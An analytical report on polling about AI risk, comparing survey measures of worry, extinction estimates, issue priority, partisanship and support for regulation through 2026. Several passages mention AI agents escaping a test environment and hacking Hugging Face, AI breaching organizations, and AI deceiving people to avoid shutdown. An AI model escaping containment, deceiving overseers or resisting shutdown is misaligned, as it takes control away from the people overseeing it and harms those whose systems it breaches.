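Wording has less influence when the claim stays the same. In its second 2023 poll, YouGov tested three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. One gave no arguments, another mentioned technology leaders' fears, and the third gave both those fears and their critics' reply. Support was between 57% and 61% in all three.

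People who agree that AI is dangerous may also have different dangers in mind. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac asked in September 2026 which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Someone in the 52% might reasonably prefer stricter policing of users to a halt in AI development, even while telling another pollster that AI threatens human survival.

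### Probabilities and time frames

People can worry about something they think is unlikely, and few pollsters have asked the public for probabilities. In the second YouGov poll of 2023, 44% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would wipe out humanity. YouGov also asked about the human race ending from any cause, which some 18% thought at least somewhat likely within ten years, and 51% within a thousand. The shorter time frame matters more for emergency measures, since a danger centuries away leaves plenty of time for ordinary politics.

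In a Future of Life Institute poll that used a scale from 0 to 100, half of respondents thought it very likely that advanced AI would significantly harm humanity. But the question was about AI whose developers had taken no proper safeguards, and significant harm could fall far short of extinction.

In March 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed an unusual group, the audience at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies faced little outside interference. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. AI researchers gave a median of 5% on a similar question in a 2023 survey.

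The respondents had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, so their answers cannot stand for the public's. The more useful result is that newcomers changed their minds easily. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate after about an hour and none lowered it. Most of the public is probably closer to those newcomers than to specialists, and an equally able speaker on the other side might move them back. If people's consent depends on which speaker they heard last, it is a weak basis for an emergency measure that might last for years.

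### Who became more worried

Americans' concern that AI will end the human race has both fallen and risen. MarketingProfs reports that it fell from 46% in YouGov's April 2023 poll to 36% by late 2024. It was 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June, according to YouGov (2025). In a 2026 YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end humanity, but respondents could have been thinking of nuclear weapons. The April 2023 poll was taken within weeks of the open letter, when the public may have been unusually anxious.

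Young adults account for much of the recent change in general worry. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%. These changes largely cancelled out in the national figure. Fox News found that worry rose 13 points among voters under 30, about twice the overall increase.

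In 2023, young adults were the most worried about extinction. YouGov found that 60% of those under 30 were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and older. Pew's surveys that year found that older adults were more concerned than younger ones about AI in daily life. Older people may have been uneasy about chatbots and automated services without believing that AI would kill everyone. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 69% of voters under 30 said regulating AI was urgent, compared with 84% of those 65 and older.

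Experience with AI also has no consistent relationship with worry about it. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, against 37% of those who never used them. In Annenberg's 2026 survey, non-users expected a worse effect on the country than users did. A Future of Life Institute poll found that 79% of people with high knowledge of AI called extinction a good reason not to build superhuman systems, against 48% of those with low knowledge. But the poll's knowledge test counted as correct the belief that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who believe this already have some reason to fear extinction, so the test may partly have sorted people by worry.

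Party differences have grown. Republicans were the more concerned party in Pew's early surveys, but their concern fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025 as Democrats' rose. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a similar reversal in confidence that AI will act in the public interest. From late 2024 to August 2026, confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

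Support for regulation has remained more bipartisan. In April 2025 Eichen and colleagues found that majorities of both parties favoured strict rules, and that party made no significant difference after controlling for factors such as age, income and ideology. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in October 2026 found that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans favoured stricter regulation. A Republican president could therefore probably regulate AI without offending most of his own voters, but would find it harder to persuade them that the country faced an emergency.

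### Publics outside the United States

At least some people outside the United States share Americans' worry about AI. In early November 2026 the polling company Russian Field and the science website Naked Science surveyed 1,800 Russian adults online. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18% said fears of AI escaping human control were definitely justified, 41% said they were more likely justified, and 31% thought them exaggerated. The pollsters asked whether the fears were justified or exaggerated, which encourages agreement less than an agree-or-disagree item does. They asked only about losing control, which would not necessarily lead to extinction.

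In Russia, 68% of people over 60 called the fears justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. YouGov found the opposite age pattern when it asked Americans about extinction from AI in 2023, so the groups most worried about AI may differ between countries.

In June 2023 the polling firm forsa telephoned 1,506 people in Germany for the federal government's press office and asked, among other things, whether they feared that AI would become uncontrollable and whether there should be legal requirements for it. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) used a statistical model to connect the answers and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's political leanings and on whether they thought the European Union's planned AI law was adequate. Germans who wanted rules were therefore partly judging an existing bill, which suggests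 that they saw AI as a subject for ordinary legislation.

Neither survey covered China, whose acceptance would matter most after that of the United States. Russian citizens have little power to make their government act on what they tell pollsters, so the majority there is even further from authorizing anything than the American majority is.

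## Where AI ranks among voters' priorities

A politician deciding what to do about AI needs to know how many people worry about it and which issues those people consider more important. To compare AI with other issues, pollsters ask people to name the country's main problem in their own words, rank a list of issues, or rate the importance of each issue separately. In 2026, the share of Americans who gave AI priority ranged from under 0.5% to more than half, depending largely on the method.

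### Problems people name themselves

Every month Gallup asks American adults, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Interviewers offer no list, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories afterwards. AI has no category of its own, and the nearest is "advancement of computers/technology". Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026) puts that category at 1% in April and under 0.5% in every other month from January to July. In July, 28% of the 1,200 adults surveyed named government and poor leadership, 12% named immigration, and 11% each named the cost of living and the economy in general. Respondents can name more than one problem, and July's answers added up to 133%, so people rarely mentioned technology even as a second or third problem.

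Some of the people in this category may have been thinking of smartphones or social media, which would make AI's share even smaller. But people who fear losing their jobs to AI may say "jobs", and Gallup would count them under unemployment. The unemployment category never rose above 3% between January and July. Even if everyone in that category had been thinking of AI, fewer than 4% of adults would have named AI in any month.

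Other worries about AI may be harder to trace. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates on communications. Mamo found voters less angry about any one use of AI than about a world that seemed to be slipping out of their control. Voters who feel this way might well name the government when Gallup asks about the country's most important problem.

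The word "today" in Gallup's question also discourages answers about future dangers. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone in the 2030s could sincerely answer "inflation", because inflation is hurting the country now. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 survey that avoided this problem. It asked registered voters which one issue they would most like to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about, so anyone worried about a future danger could say so. Of 2,779 voters, 29% chose something economic, 9% government ethics and reform, 7% immigration and 5% healthcare. The report listed every answer that at least 4% of voters gave, and AI was not on the list. The word "today" is therefore unlikely to be the main reason AI ranks so low.

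People who can name only one issue may leave out others they care about a lot. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) let 1,146 adults name up to five issues they wanted the government to work on in the coming year. About seven in ten named something economic, 44% immigration and 41% healthcare. The summary doesn't mention AI, though it covers smaller subjects such as abortion and women's rights, which 4% named. A few per cent may still have named AI, since pollsters tend to highlight changes and may have included abortion because mentions of it had fallen from 16% a year earlier.

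Answers to open-ended questions can change quickly in response to events. In Gallup's surveys, the share of respondents naming war in the Middle East rose from under 0.5% in February 2026 to 8% in April, after fighting with Iran began, then fell to 3% by July. The share naming AI had no comparable jump in those months.

An issue can still matter to politicians when very few people name it in answer to an open question. Guns also drew under 0.5% in every month from January to July, and nobody named them in June, yet American legislators have long feared the issue public for guns. About a million people would make up 0.4% of American adults. AI could have an issue public of that size without it showing up clearly in a sample of 1,200.

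### Lists in order

AI does better when pollsters offer a list of issues than when they ask an open question, because the list reminds people that the issue exists. In a strict ranking, respondents have to put one issue ahead of another. Pollsters often let people rate each issue separately instead, then sort the issues by how many people gave each the top rating, so nobody has to choose between them. With either method, the result depends on what else is on the list. Splitting the economy into inflation, jobs, taxes and fuel prices will push AI down several places, while adding a number of minor causes will raise its relative position.

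Axios' *Poll* (2023) reports an early poll from late October 2023, five months after the statement on extinction. Morning Consult asked 2,203 adults about 15 possible priorities, and regulating the use of AI came 11th. It was a top priority for 27% and an important but lower priority for another 33%. Preventing a government shutdown came first, followed by reducing the deficit, reforming healthcare and stimulating the economy. Regulating technology companies came 14th, just ahead of legalizing marijuana.

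In the same poll, 69% of respondents were concerned about the development of AI, so at least 42% were concerned about AI without calling its regulation a top priority. Comparisons between concern and priority usually rely on two polls, whose samples and dates may not match, but here the same people answered both questions.

AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in an April 2026 poll by Blue Rose Research, data analyst David Shor's firm, though it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* accurately describes it as a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion, but 28 issues still ranked higher.

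Most of the AI questions that Gizmodo describes were about work. Nearly four in five respondents were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from losing jobs to AI, and more than three in four were concerned that AI would eliminate whole industries before alternatives became available. AI probably rose on the list mainly as an economic issue, and the results do not show whether fear of extinction contributed.

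### Ratings of one issue at a time

Before the November 2026 midterm congressional elections, pollsters mostly asked voters to rate the importance of issues. In the standard wording published by Gallup (2018), voters say how important each issue will be to their vote for Congress, from "extremely important" to "not that important". Someone who calls AI very important can say the same of every other issue. In October 2018, Gallup found that a majority of registered voters rated each of 11 issues, out of 12, extremely or very important. The exception was the investigation into Russian involvement in the 2016 election, at 45%.

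In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, which ranked it 11th of 16 issues. The economy ranked first, at 84%. The 16 percentages add up to 823%, so the average voter called about eight issues very important. The share of voters likely to base their vote on AI is therefore much smaller than 44%, since most of those who called it very important probably had several other issues to weigh against it.

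AI scored lower on a stricter measure. In an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults conducted from 8 to 12 October, 35% included AI among the most important issues for their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The economy drew 85%, the cost of living 84%, healthcare 69% and the war in Iran 64%. Immigration and crime were also lower priorities, according to KSAT's *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change in Washington* (2026), so AI was one of several much-discussed subjects that trailed far behind household costs.

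In Gallup's October survey of 1,057 registered voters, 50% called the economy extremely important, the strongest rating, and the same share said so of healthcare, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*. Climate change came last of 11 topics, at 29%. EconoTimes gives 30% for the construction of data centers, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs. The top and bottom issues were only 21 points apart, partly because no more than half of voters gave even the economy the strongest rating.

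Pew also found that AI was very important to 54% of voters who backed Democratic candidates and 34% of those who backed Republicans. Some of this difference probably has little to do with AI, since Democratic supporters gave higher ratings on 12 of the 16 issues. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) likewise found that Democrats attached more importance than Republicans to most of Gallup's topics.

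Voters seem to rate issues as more important when their party is out of power. In 2022, under a Democratic president, 92% of Republican voters and 65% of Democratic voters told Pew that the economy was very important to their vote. In 2026, under a Republican president, 82% of Republican voters and 88% of Democratic voters said so. It is therefore fairer to compare how each party's voters rank the issues. AI came ninth among Democratic supporters and 12th among Republican supporters, a much smaller difference than the 20-point gap in ratings suggests.

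### The same issues on two measures

A very low figure on an open question is easier to interpret next to the figures for other issues. For each issue, the table shows the share of adults who named it the country's most important problem in Gallup's July survey and the share of registered voters who told Pew in the autumn that it was very important to their vote.

| Issue | Named as most important problem (Gallup) | Very important to vote (Pew Research Center) |
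|---|---|---|
| Economy | 28% (all economic problems) | 84% |
| Democracy | 4% (with elections) | 73% |
| Healthcare | 4% | 68% |
| Immigration | 12% | 59% |
| Crime | 2% | 52% |
| Abortion | 1% | 46% |
| Guns | Under 0.5% | 45% |
| AI | Under 0.5% (all computers and technology) | 44% |
| Environment and climate | 1% | 41% |
| Race | 5% | 36% |

The comparison is rough because the two surveys differ in date and in whom they covered, but it shows that large gaps between the measures are normal. Only 4% of adults named healthcare, while 68% of voters called it very important, and a candidate would be unwise to ignore healthcare because of the 4%. The gap for AI, which almost nobody named but almost half rated highly, is therefore weak evidence that people were insincere in their ratings.

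Fewer people rated race as very important than AI, but at least ten times as many named race as a top problem. About seven people rated race very important for every one who named it as a top problem, compared with at least 88 for AI. Concern about AI therefore seems broader but less intense than concern about race. The pattern for guns is the same as for AI, though, so it does not rule out a small group of voters who care about little besides AI.

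### What voters reported in November 2026

CBS News interviewed thousands of voters for its 2026 midterm exit poll, at polling places on election day and during the weeks before. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. About nine in ten called the cost of living a major factor (CBS News, election night report, 2026), and about as many said the same of corruption.

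When voters had to choose the country's most important problem, about four in ten chose the economy and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to Mediafax's *Americanii s-au întors împotriva lui Trump*, a Romanian report on the Associated Press's poll of voters. That left about three in ten for all other issues combined.

The lowest figure came from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, told a *Newsweek* webinar a week after the election that AI was "literally the bottom option" among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. A spoken remark is weaker evidence than a published questionnaire, but the figure is close to Gallup's.

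The CBS and Cygnal figures differ by a factor of more than 50, but both can be right because voters can call several issues major factors and still choose only one as decisive. If nine in ten voters called the cost of living a major factor and more than half said the same of AI data centers, at least four in ten must have said both. Most of these people would presumably choose the cost of living if they had to pick one. Many others could choose democracy or corruption, which would leave very few voters who put AI first.

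The two polls also asked about different things. Buchanan was talking about AI, whereas the exit poll's figure is for AI data centers. A voter worried about a planned building's effect on electricity bills or water use can call data centers a major factor without having any opinion of AI itself, and another who fears for her job may give the same answer because the phrase contains "AI". Suppose 35% of voters care strongly about AI and 30% about data centers. A question covering both could draw anywhere from 35%, if the smaller group falls entirely within the larger, to 65%, if the groups do not overlap. AI alone drew 35% in AP-NORC's poll and 44% in Pew's, both below the exit poll's figure, although their questions also had different labels.

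It is also unclear whether an issue that voters call a major factor affects which candidate they choose, because people can list as factors everything they were unhappy about on the day. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area and that Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Some of those candidates may have opposed data centers too, in which case their supporters did not have to choose between the issue and their party. In other races, party loyalty may have been stronger than opposition to data centers.

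Many voters may not have known which candidate to prefer on AI anyway. When Daniller and colleagues asked adults in July which party they agreed with on 12 areas of policy, 51% agreed with neither on AI, compared with 33% on the budget deficit, the next highest figure. AI is unlikely to decide many votes while about half of adults agree with neither party on it.

Buchanan also reported that when his firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and pharmaceutical companies. The question invited people to name targets, so the answers probably overstate how much they want action. Even so, the result complicates the 1% figure, because it suggests that many people who had not voted on AI would accept a politician acting against the industry.

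### How far "low priority" still holds

AI ranked in a similar position, well below the middle, on three lists of issues from 2023 and 2026. In Morning Consult's 2023 poll, 10 of the 14 other issues (71%) ranked above regulating AI. In Blue Rose's April 2026 list, 28 of the 38 others (74%) ranked above AI, as did 10 of the 15 others (67%) in Pew's list that autumn. The questions and lists differ too much to show a trend. Blue Rose's own year-on-year comparison is better evidence of change, and it found a rise.

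AI appears to have become a higher priority in absolute terms. In 2023, 27% called regulating AI a top priority. In 2026, 35% placed AI among the most important issues for their vote, and 44% called it very important. Some of the increase may come from the wording, since "very important" is an easier standard to meet than "top priority".

AI has recently become a campaign issue through data centers. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, both made data centers central to their campaigns, according to CBS News. Their focus on the subject suggests they expected voters to care about it. Congressional staff were slower to see AI as a priority for voters. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (April 2026) found that 6% of senior staff expected AI and data centers to be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% expected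 inflation and the cost of living to be.

Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, told the *Newsweek* webinar that AI was only beginning to drive elections. He may be right, since an issue that many people already rate as important can more easily become a top priority than one they have never considered. If unemployment rose and people blamed AI, for example, some of those who now put the economy first might name AI instead. Pollsters would then record a sharp increase in AI's priority, even though people's worry about their livelihoods had stayed much the same.

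That would still not show that the public had given priority to human survival. None of these questions mentions extinction, and Pew's 44%, like the figures for general worry, could include many people who were thinking of something else. Open-ended and pick-one questions come closer than ratings to showing whether people would put AI ahead of other issues, and almost nobody has put AI first when answering them.

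Even they are an imperfect test, because a person may want the government to act on a danger immediately without thinking it is the country's biggest problem. A pollster could measure this more directly by asking whether Congress should deal with the risk of extinction from AI before prices, and what higher costs or slower growth people would accept to make that happen. Voters who said yes would be giving AI the kind of priority that an emergency requires.

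## Why worry about AI does not become a priority

In mid-2026, The Argument polled voters about AI extinction risk and their priorities. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. The remaining 2% or so who thought extinction likely did put AI in their top two, and they make up roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, between 5% and 6% put AI in their top two. These shares are approximate because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to make people hardly more likely to treat AI as a priority.

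Researchers and pollsters have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be true of the same voter.

### Opinions without weight

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many survey answers do not express opinions. American researchers had asked the same people the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, so many people changed sides with so little pattern that Converse concluded they were answering more or less at random. People who make up a view for an interviewer have no reason to vote on it.

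Jon Krosnick, a social psychologist, gave a milder account in 1990. He thought that people hold real opinions on many subjects but care deeply about only a few, and that the opinions they care about are steadier and affect their votes more. In his view, each person belongs to only a few "issue publics", the groups of people who care deeply about a particular issue.

If Converse is right about AI, small changes in question wording should shift answers in all directions, whereas if Krosnick is right, the answers should stay stable but have few consequences. Some evidence favours Converse. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 34% of adults said they knew "just some" about AI and 19% said "hardly anything". People who know that little may well answer from a vague impression.

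Opinions about regulation look more stable than that. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* tested eight versions of a question about federal oversight of advanced AI. Support ranged from 59% to 78%, and supporters outnumbered opponents by at least five to two in every version. The institute is an advocacy group, and opponents of regulation might have written harsher versions, but random answers would not produce a large majority eight times. The German survey that Cremaschi and colleagues analysed suggests the same, since respondents seemed to judge new rules by whether existing policy was adequate.

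A steady national figure, like Pew's share of people more concerned than excited about AI, is weaker evidence of stable individual opinions than it looks. The total stays the same if as many people move one way as the other, and Converse found this kind of movement. Only repeated interviews with the same people could show whether it is happening with AI. For now, Krosnick's account seems to fit opinions on regulation, while Converse's may fit beliefs about extinction, which newcomers at the Harvard talk revised within about an hour.

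### Distant and hard to picture

Warnings about extinction may also fail because nobody has experienced anything like it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, point out that people tend to dismiss reminders of their own death and to underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapid AI progress sound unrealistic. People also engage more readily with information they can connect to their own lives.

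In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Fifteen times, each person saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

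This method forces a ranking, so one theme must come last even if all six would persuade people. Every participant saw messages on several themes, so the test cannot show that a warning about extinction has no effect. It recorded which messages people found compelling but not whether anyone then signed a petition or contacted a representative.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) offers better evidence that extinction is hard to picture. In one of its experiments, 4,800 Americans rated catastrophic risks from AI as less likely within ten years than present harms such as bias and misinformation. They also rated the impact of a catastrophe, if it happened, about the same as that of the present harms, which low odds alone would not explain. Anyone who seriously imagined the end of humanity would presumably rate it far worse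 than misinformation, although a ten-point scale leaves limited room above a harm that already scores high.

People seem to want more protection from AI as it gets closer to them. According to The Argument, voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most common.

### Daily costs

Money troubles could keep AI off people's lists of priorities in two ways. People may have a limited capacity for worry, so that anxiety about the rent makes them worry less about AI. Or they may worry about both and put the rent first when they have to choose.

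Critics of the 2023 warnings had argued that talk of extinction would distract people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim, a version of the first idea, in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

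The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms rose by 0.18 points. In the second, readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the third experiment found no such drop. Worrying about one AI risk does not appear to make people worry less about another, at least as individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, adds that funders and regulators might still shift their attention. The experiments did not test this, and they did not compare worry about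 AI with worry about prices.

Polls that make people choose between issues fit the second idea better, but prices are only part of the reason AI ranks low. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1,012 voters picked the biggest issue facing the country from a list, and then the second biggest. The cost of living drew 29% of first choices and AI drew 1%. If prices alone were keeping AI out, it should have done much better as a second choice, among people who had already picked prices. It drew 3% of second choices, against 15% for political corruption and 13% for jobs and the economy, so voters evidently put several other issues ahead of AI as well.

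Voters may also express worry about AI as worry about money. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) describes voters who see the two as a single threat, in which new technology is used against them in an economy already rigged for the elite. This could explain much of why worry about losing jobs to AI does not make AI a priority, but it hardly explains why worry about extinction does not.

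### Nothing to be done

People are more likely to act on a worry if they think acting will help. Political scientists call this belief "efficacy", and distinguish people's confidence in their own ability to take part in politics from their confidence that government will respond.

Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, feared losing his job to self-driving trucks and mentioned the killer robots of *Terminator*. He then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." In focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about jobs, which did best in the message test, might therefore lead people to retrain rather than vote differently.

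Surveys suggest that such feelings are common but not universal. In June 2026 the polling firm Verasight found that 48% of 1,690 people worried that AI would make them lose control over decisions affecting their lives, while 51% felt confident they could keep up with the changes. Both questions are more about private life than politics, and neither measures whether people think a vote or a letter could change AI policy. Americans did vote on data centers when their local ballots included a measure on them, so having something definite to do probably matters.

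### No party to vote for

Voters tend to trust one party more on certain issues, as Americans currently trust Republicans more on crime. Political scientists call this issue ownership. A party gains by talking about an issue it owns, and its supporters come to see that issue as important. If neither party owns AI, neither has much reason to campaign on it, and a worried voter has no obvious way to vote on it.

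Neither party had a clear advantage on AI in 2026. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that in AP-NORC's autumn poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Most of the rest trusted both equally. Only about half of those who identified with a party thought their own was better on AI, and roughly three in ten chose neither. An NBC News poll reported by The Washington Times (2026) in March also found that voters trusted neither party to deal adequately with AI.

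Results differ when pollsters push people to choose a party. When Fox News (2026) asked in April which party would handle AI better, 51% said the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. Only 3% gave no preference, so the answers probably reflect party loyalty more than views on AI.

It is harder to show that missing ownership causes low priority. The causation could run the other way, since parties have little reason to develop a distinctive position on an issue that decides few votes. Ownership might also make it harder to win broad consent to emergency measures. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. If the Democrats made the issue their own, it might become a higher priority for their voters while Republicans came to see it as a partisan cause.

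### What the experiments measured

Advocates sometimes cite studies in which briefly exposing people to the argument about extinction changes their minds. Most of these studies measured agreement, which can rise without AI becoming a higher priority for anyone.

Kestin and Soares studied a Harvard event with a 13-minute talk by Soares, a conversation of about 35 minutes in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and audience questions. Attendees' estimates of the danger rose, and the share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority went from 73% to 85%. That question also measures agreement, despite the word "priority", because nobody had to put AI ahead of anything else. The study had no control group, and the speaker was one of its investigators.

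In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, 79% of people said they were more concerned after spending about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. These changes were self-reported, and some people may have given the answer they thought the researcher wanted.

A real incident seems to persuade people who are not convinced by expert warnings. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) describes two rounds of tests in which groups of conservatives and liberals used dials to register their reactions to a script. In late July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round in August, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents, programs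 that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. Participants now found catastrophe plausible, and many were horrified. Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not fully explain the difference. Participants in the first round had supported the proposed safety policies whether or not they feared catastrophe.

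| Study | Design | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Three randomized experiments with control groups, 10,800 people | Ratings of risk; they also recorded petition signing and the importance of other issues, but the main article reports only the ratings |
| Kestin and Soares | Before and after one event, 89 people, no control group | Agreement and estimated probability |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Forced ranking of 18 messages, 1,063 people, no control group | How compelling each message was compared with the others |
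| *Effective AI Outreach* | Pilot, about three minutes of material | Self-reported change in concern and support |
| Engagious | Two rounds of focus groups with different scripts | Reactions to messages and policies |

### The summer of 2026 as a test

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden incident that pushes an issue up the agenda. Thomas Birkland, who studied disasters such as oil spills and earthquakes in the 1990s, described these events as rare, harmful, and known to the public at about the same time as to officials. People outside government can therefore demand action before officials have decided how to explain the event. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, compares AI to abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but they did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme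 Court ended it in 2022.

In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged the attack on Hugging Face, and Pointer lists other cases in which AI agents breached private companies, research institutions and government agencies. Industry leaders called for a slowdown, and in September OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns. If the public was only waiting for the danger to become real, these events should have sharply raised AI's priority.

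| Measure | Before | After | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as the top issue | 1% in June (Echelon Insights) | 1% in November (Cygnal, in Mills) | No: the country's biggest issue, then what drove people's votes |
| AI could get out of control and endanger humankind | About the same in August 2025 (Reuters/Ipsos) | 62% in October (Reuters/Ipsos) | Yes |
| AI is developing too fast | 71% in May (Economist/YouGov) | 64% in September (AP-NORC) | No |
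| Neither party on AI | 51% agreed with neither, 6–12 July (Pew Research Center) | 39% trusted neither, 24–28 September (AP-NORC) | No |

None of these readings shows a jump in worry or priority. Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), the next edition of Echelon's poll, put AI at 2% of first choices. The one-point change from the previous edition could easily be chance, and AI's combined share of first and second choices stayed at 4%. By contrast, Gallup's surveys showed a clear jump within two months of the start of fighting with Iran.

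These comparisons cannot show that the incidents had no effect. The war, rising prices and an election campaign competed for attention in the same months, and there was no control group of Americans unexposed to the news. Three of the four comparisons also use different questions, the fourth spans 14 months, and a small group of people who care strongly about AI could have doubled in size without a detectable change in the polls.

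Many people may also not have known about the Hugging Face attack, since most participants in Engagious' groups had never heard of it. A flat poll could therefore mean that people heard the news and were not moved by it, or that they never heard it, and anyone trying to raise the issue would need to respond quite differently in each case. The details came out over several weeks, so there was no single day of shock. The known victims were organizations, and few voters lost anything they would have noticed. An incident that killed people or shut down a hospital might have a very different effect.

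Focusing events can also work without changing the wider public's priorities, if legislators and officials react directly. Polls of voters would miss that.

### Leaving it to others

Voters may give AI low priority because they reasonably judge that others should handle a technical danger, whereas each of these explanations treats low priority as a shortfall. Most people want aircraft inspectors to be strict, but hardly anyone names aviation safety as the country's biggest problem, because they assume the inspectors are doing their job. A voter could similarly want strict rules for AI but focus her own political attention on rent and wages, where she knows what she wants.

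*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides some support for this view. In a survey experiment, respondents chose between packages of rules that differed in their aims, how they would be made and at what level. People who saw more risk in AI more strongly preferred safety to innovation, but their sense of risk made less difference to their views on how and at what level the rules should be made. They may have cared about the goal and been content to leave the arrangements to others. That would be sensible, since many Americans tell pollsters that they know little about AI.

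However, Americans do not agree on whom to delegate AI oversight to. In the December 2025 poll reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, women and younger voters leaned towards oversight by the technology industry, while men and people aged 65 and over preferred Congress. In AP-NORC's autumn poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in the United States and four European countries in which 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. Some liberals in Engagious' groups doubted that companies would obey new rules or that government could enforce them.

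This reading therefore fits voters who think the danger is real but small and who trust at least one of the institutions in charge. It fits less well for the 27% who told The Argument that extinction was likely, because most of them presumably doubt that whoever is handling the problem now will succeed.

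## Which measures the majority supports

Most Americans want the government to regulate AI, but a law requiring companies to test their products is normal politics. On the stricter reading of the Copenhagen School, an audience also has to support the extraordinary measures themselves, so polls about specific measures are the most useful.

Proposals for controlling AI include disclosure and testing, licences, liability for harm, a pause in training, a ban on superintelligence, and an enforced international treaty, listed roughly from least to most extraordinary.

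### Where ordinary regulation ends

Governments routinely tell companies how to make and sell things, and they sometimes ban one use of a technology. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) divides AI policy into softer regulation, which slows development or limits some uses without direct enforcement, and stronger regulation, which bans things outright, such as the European Union's ban on identifying people through live biometric surveillance. That ban is strict, but it is still ordinary regulation because it covers only one use of the technology.

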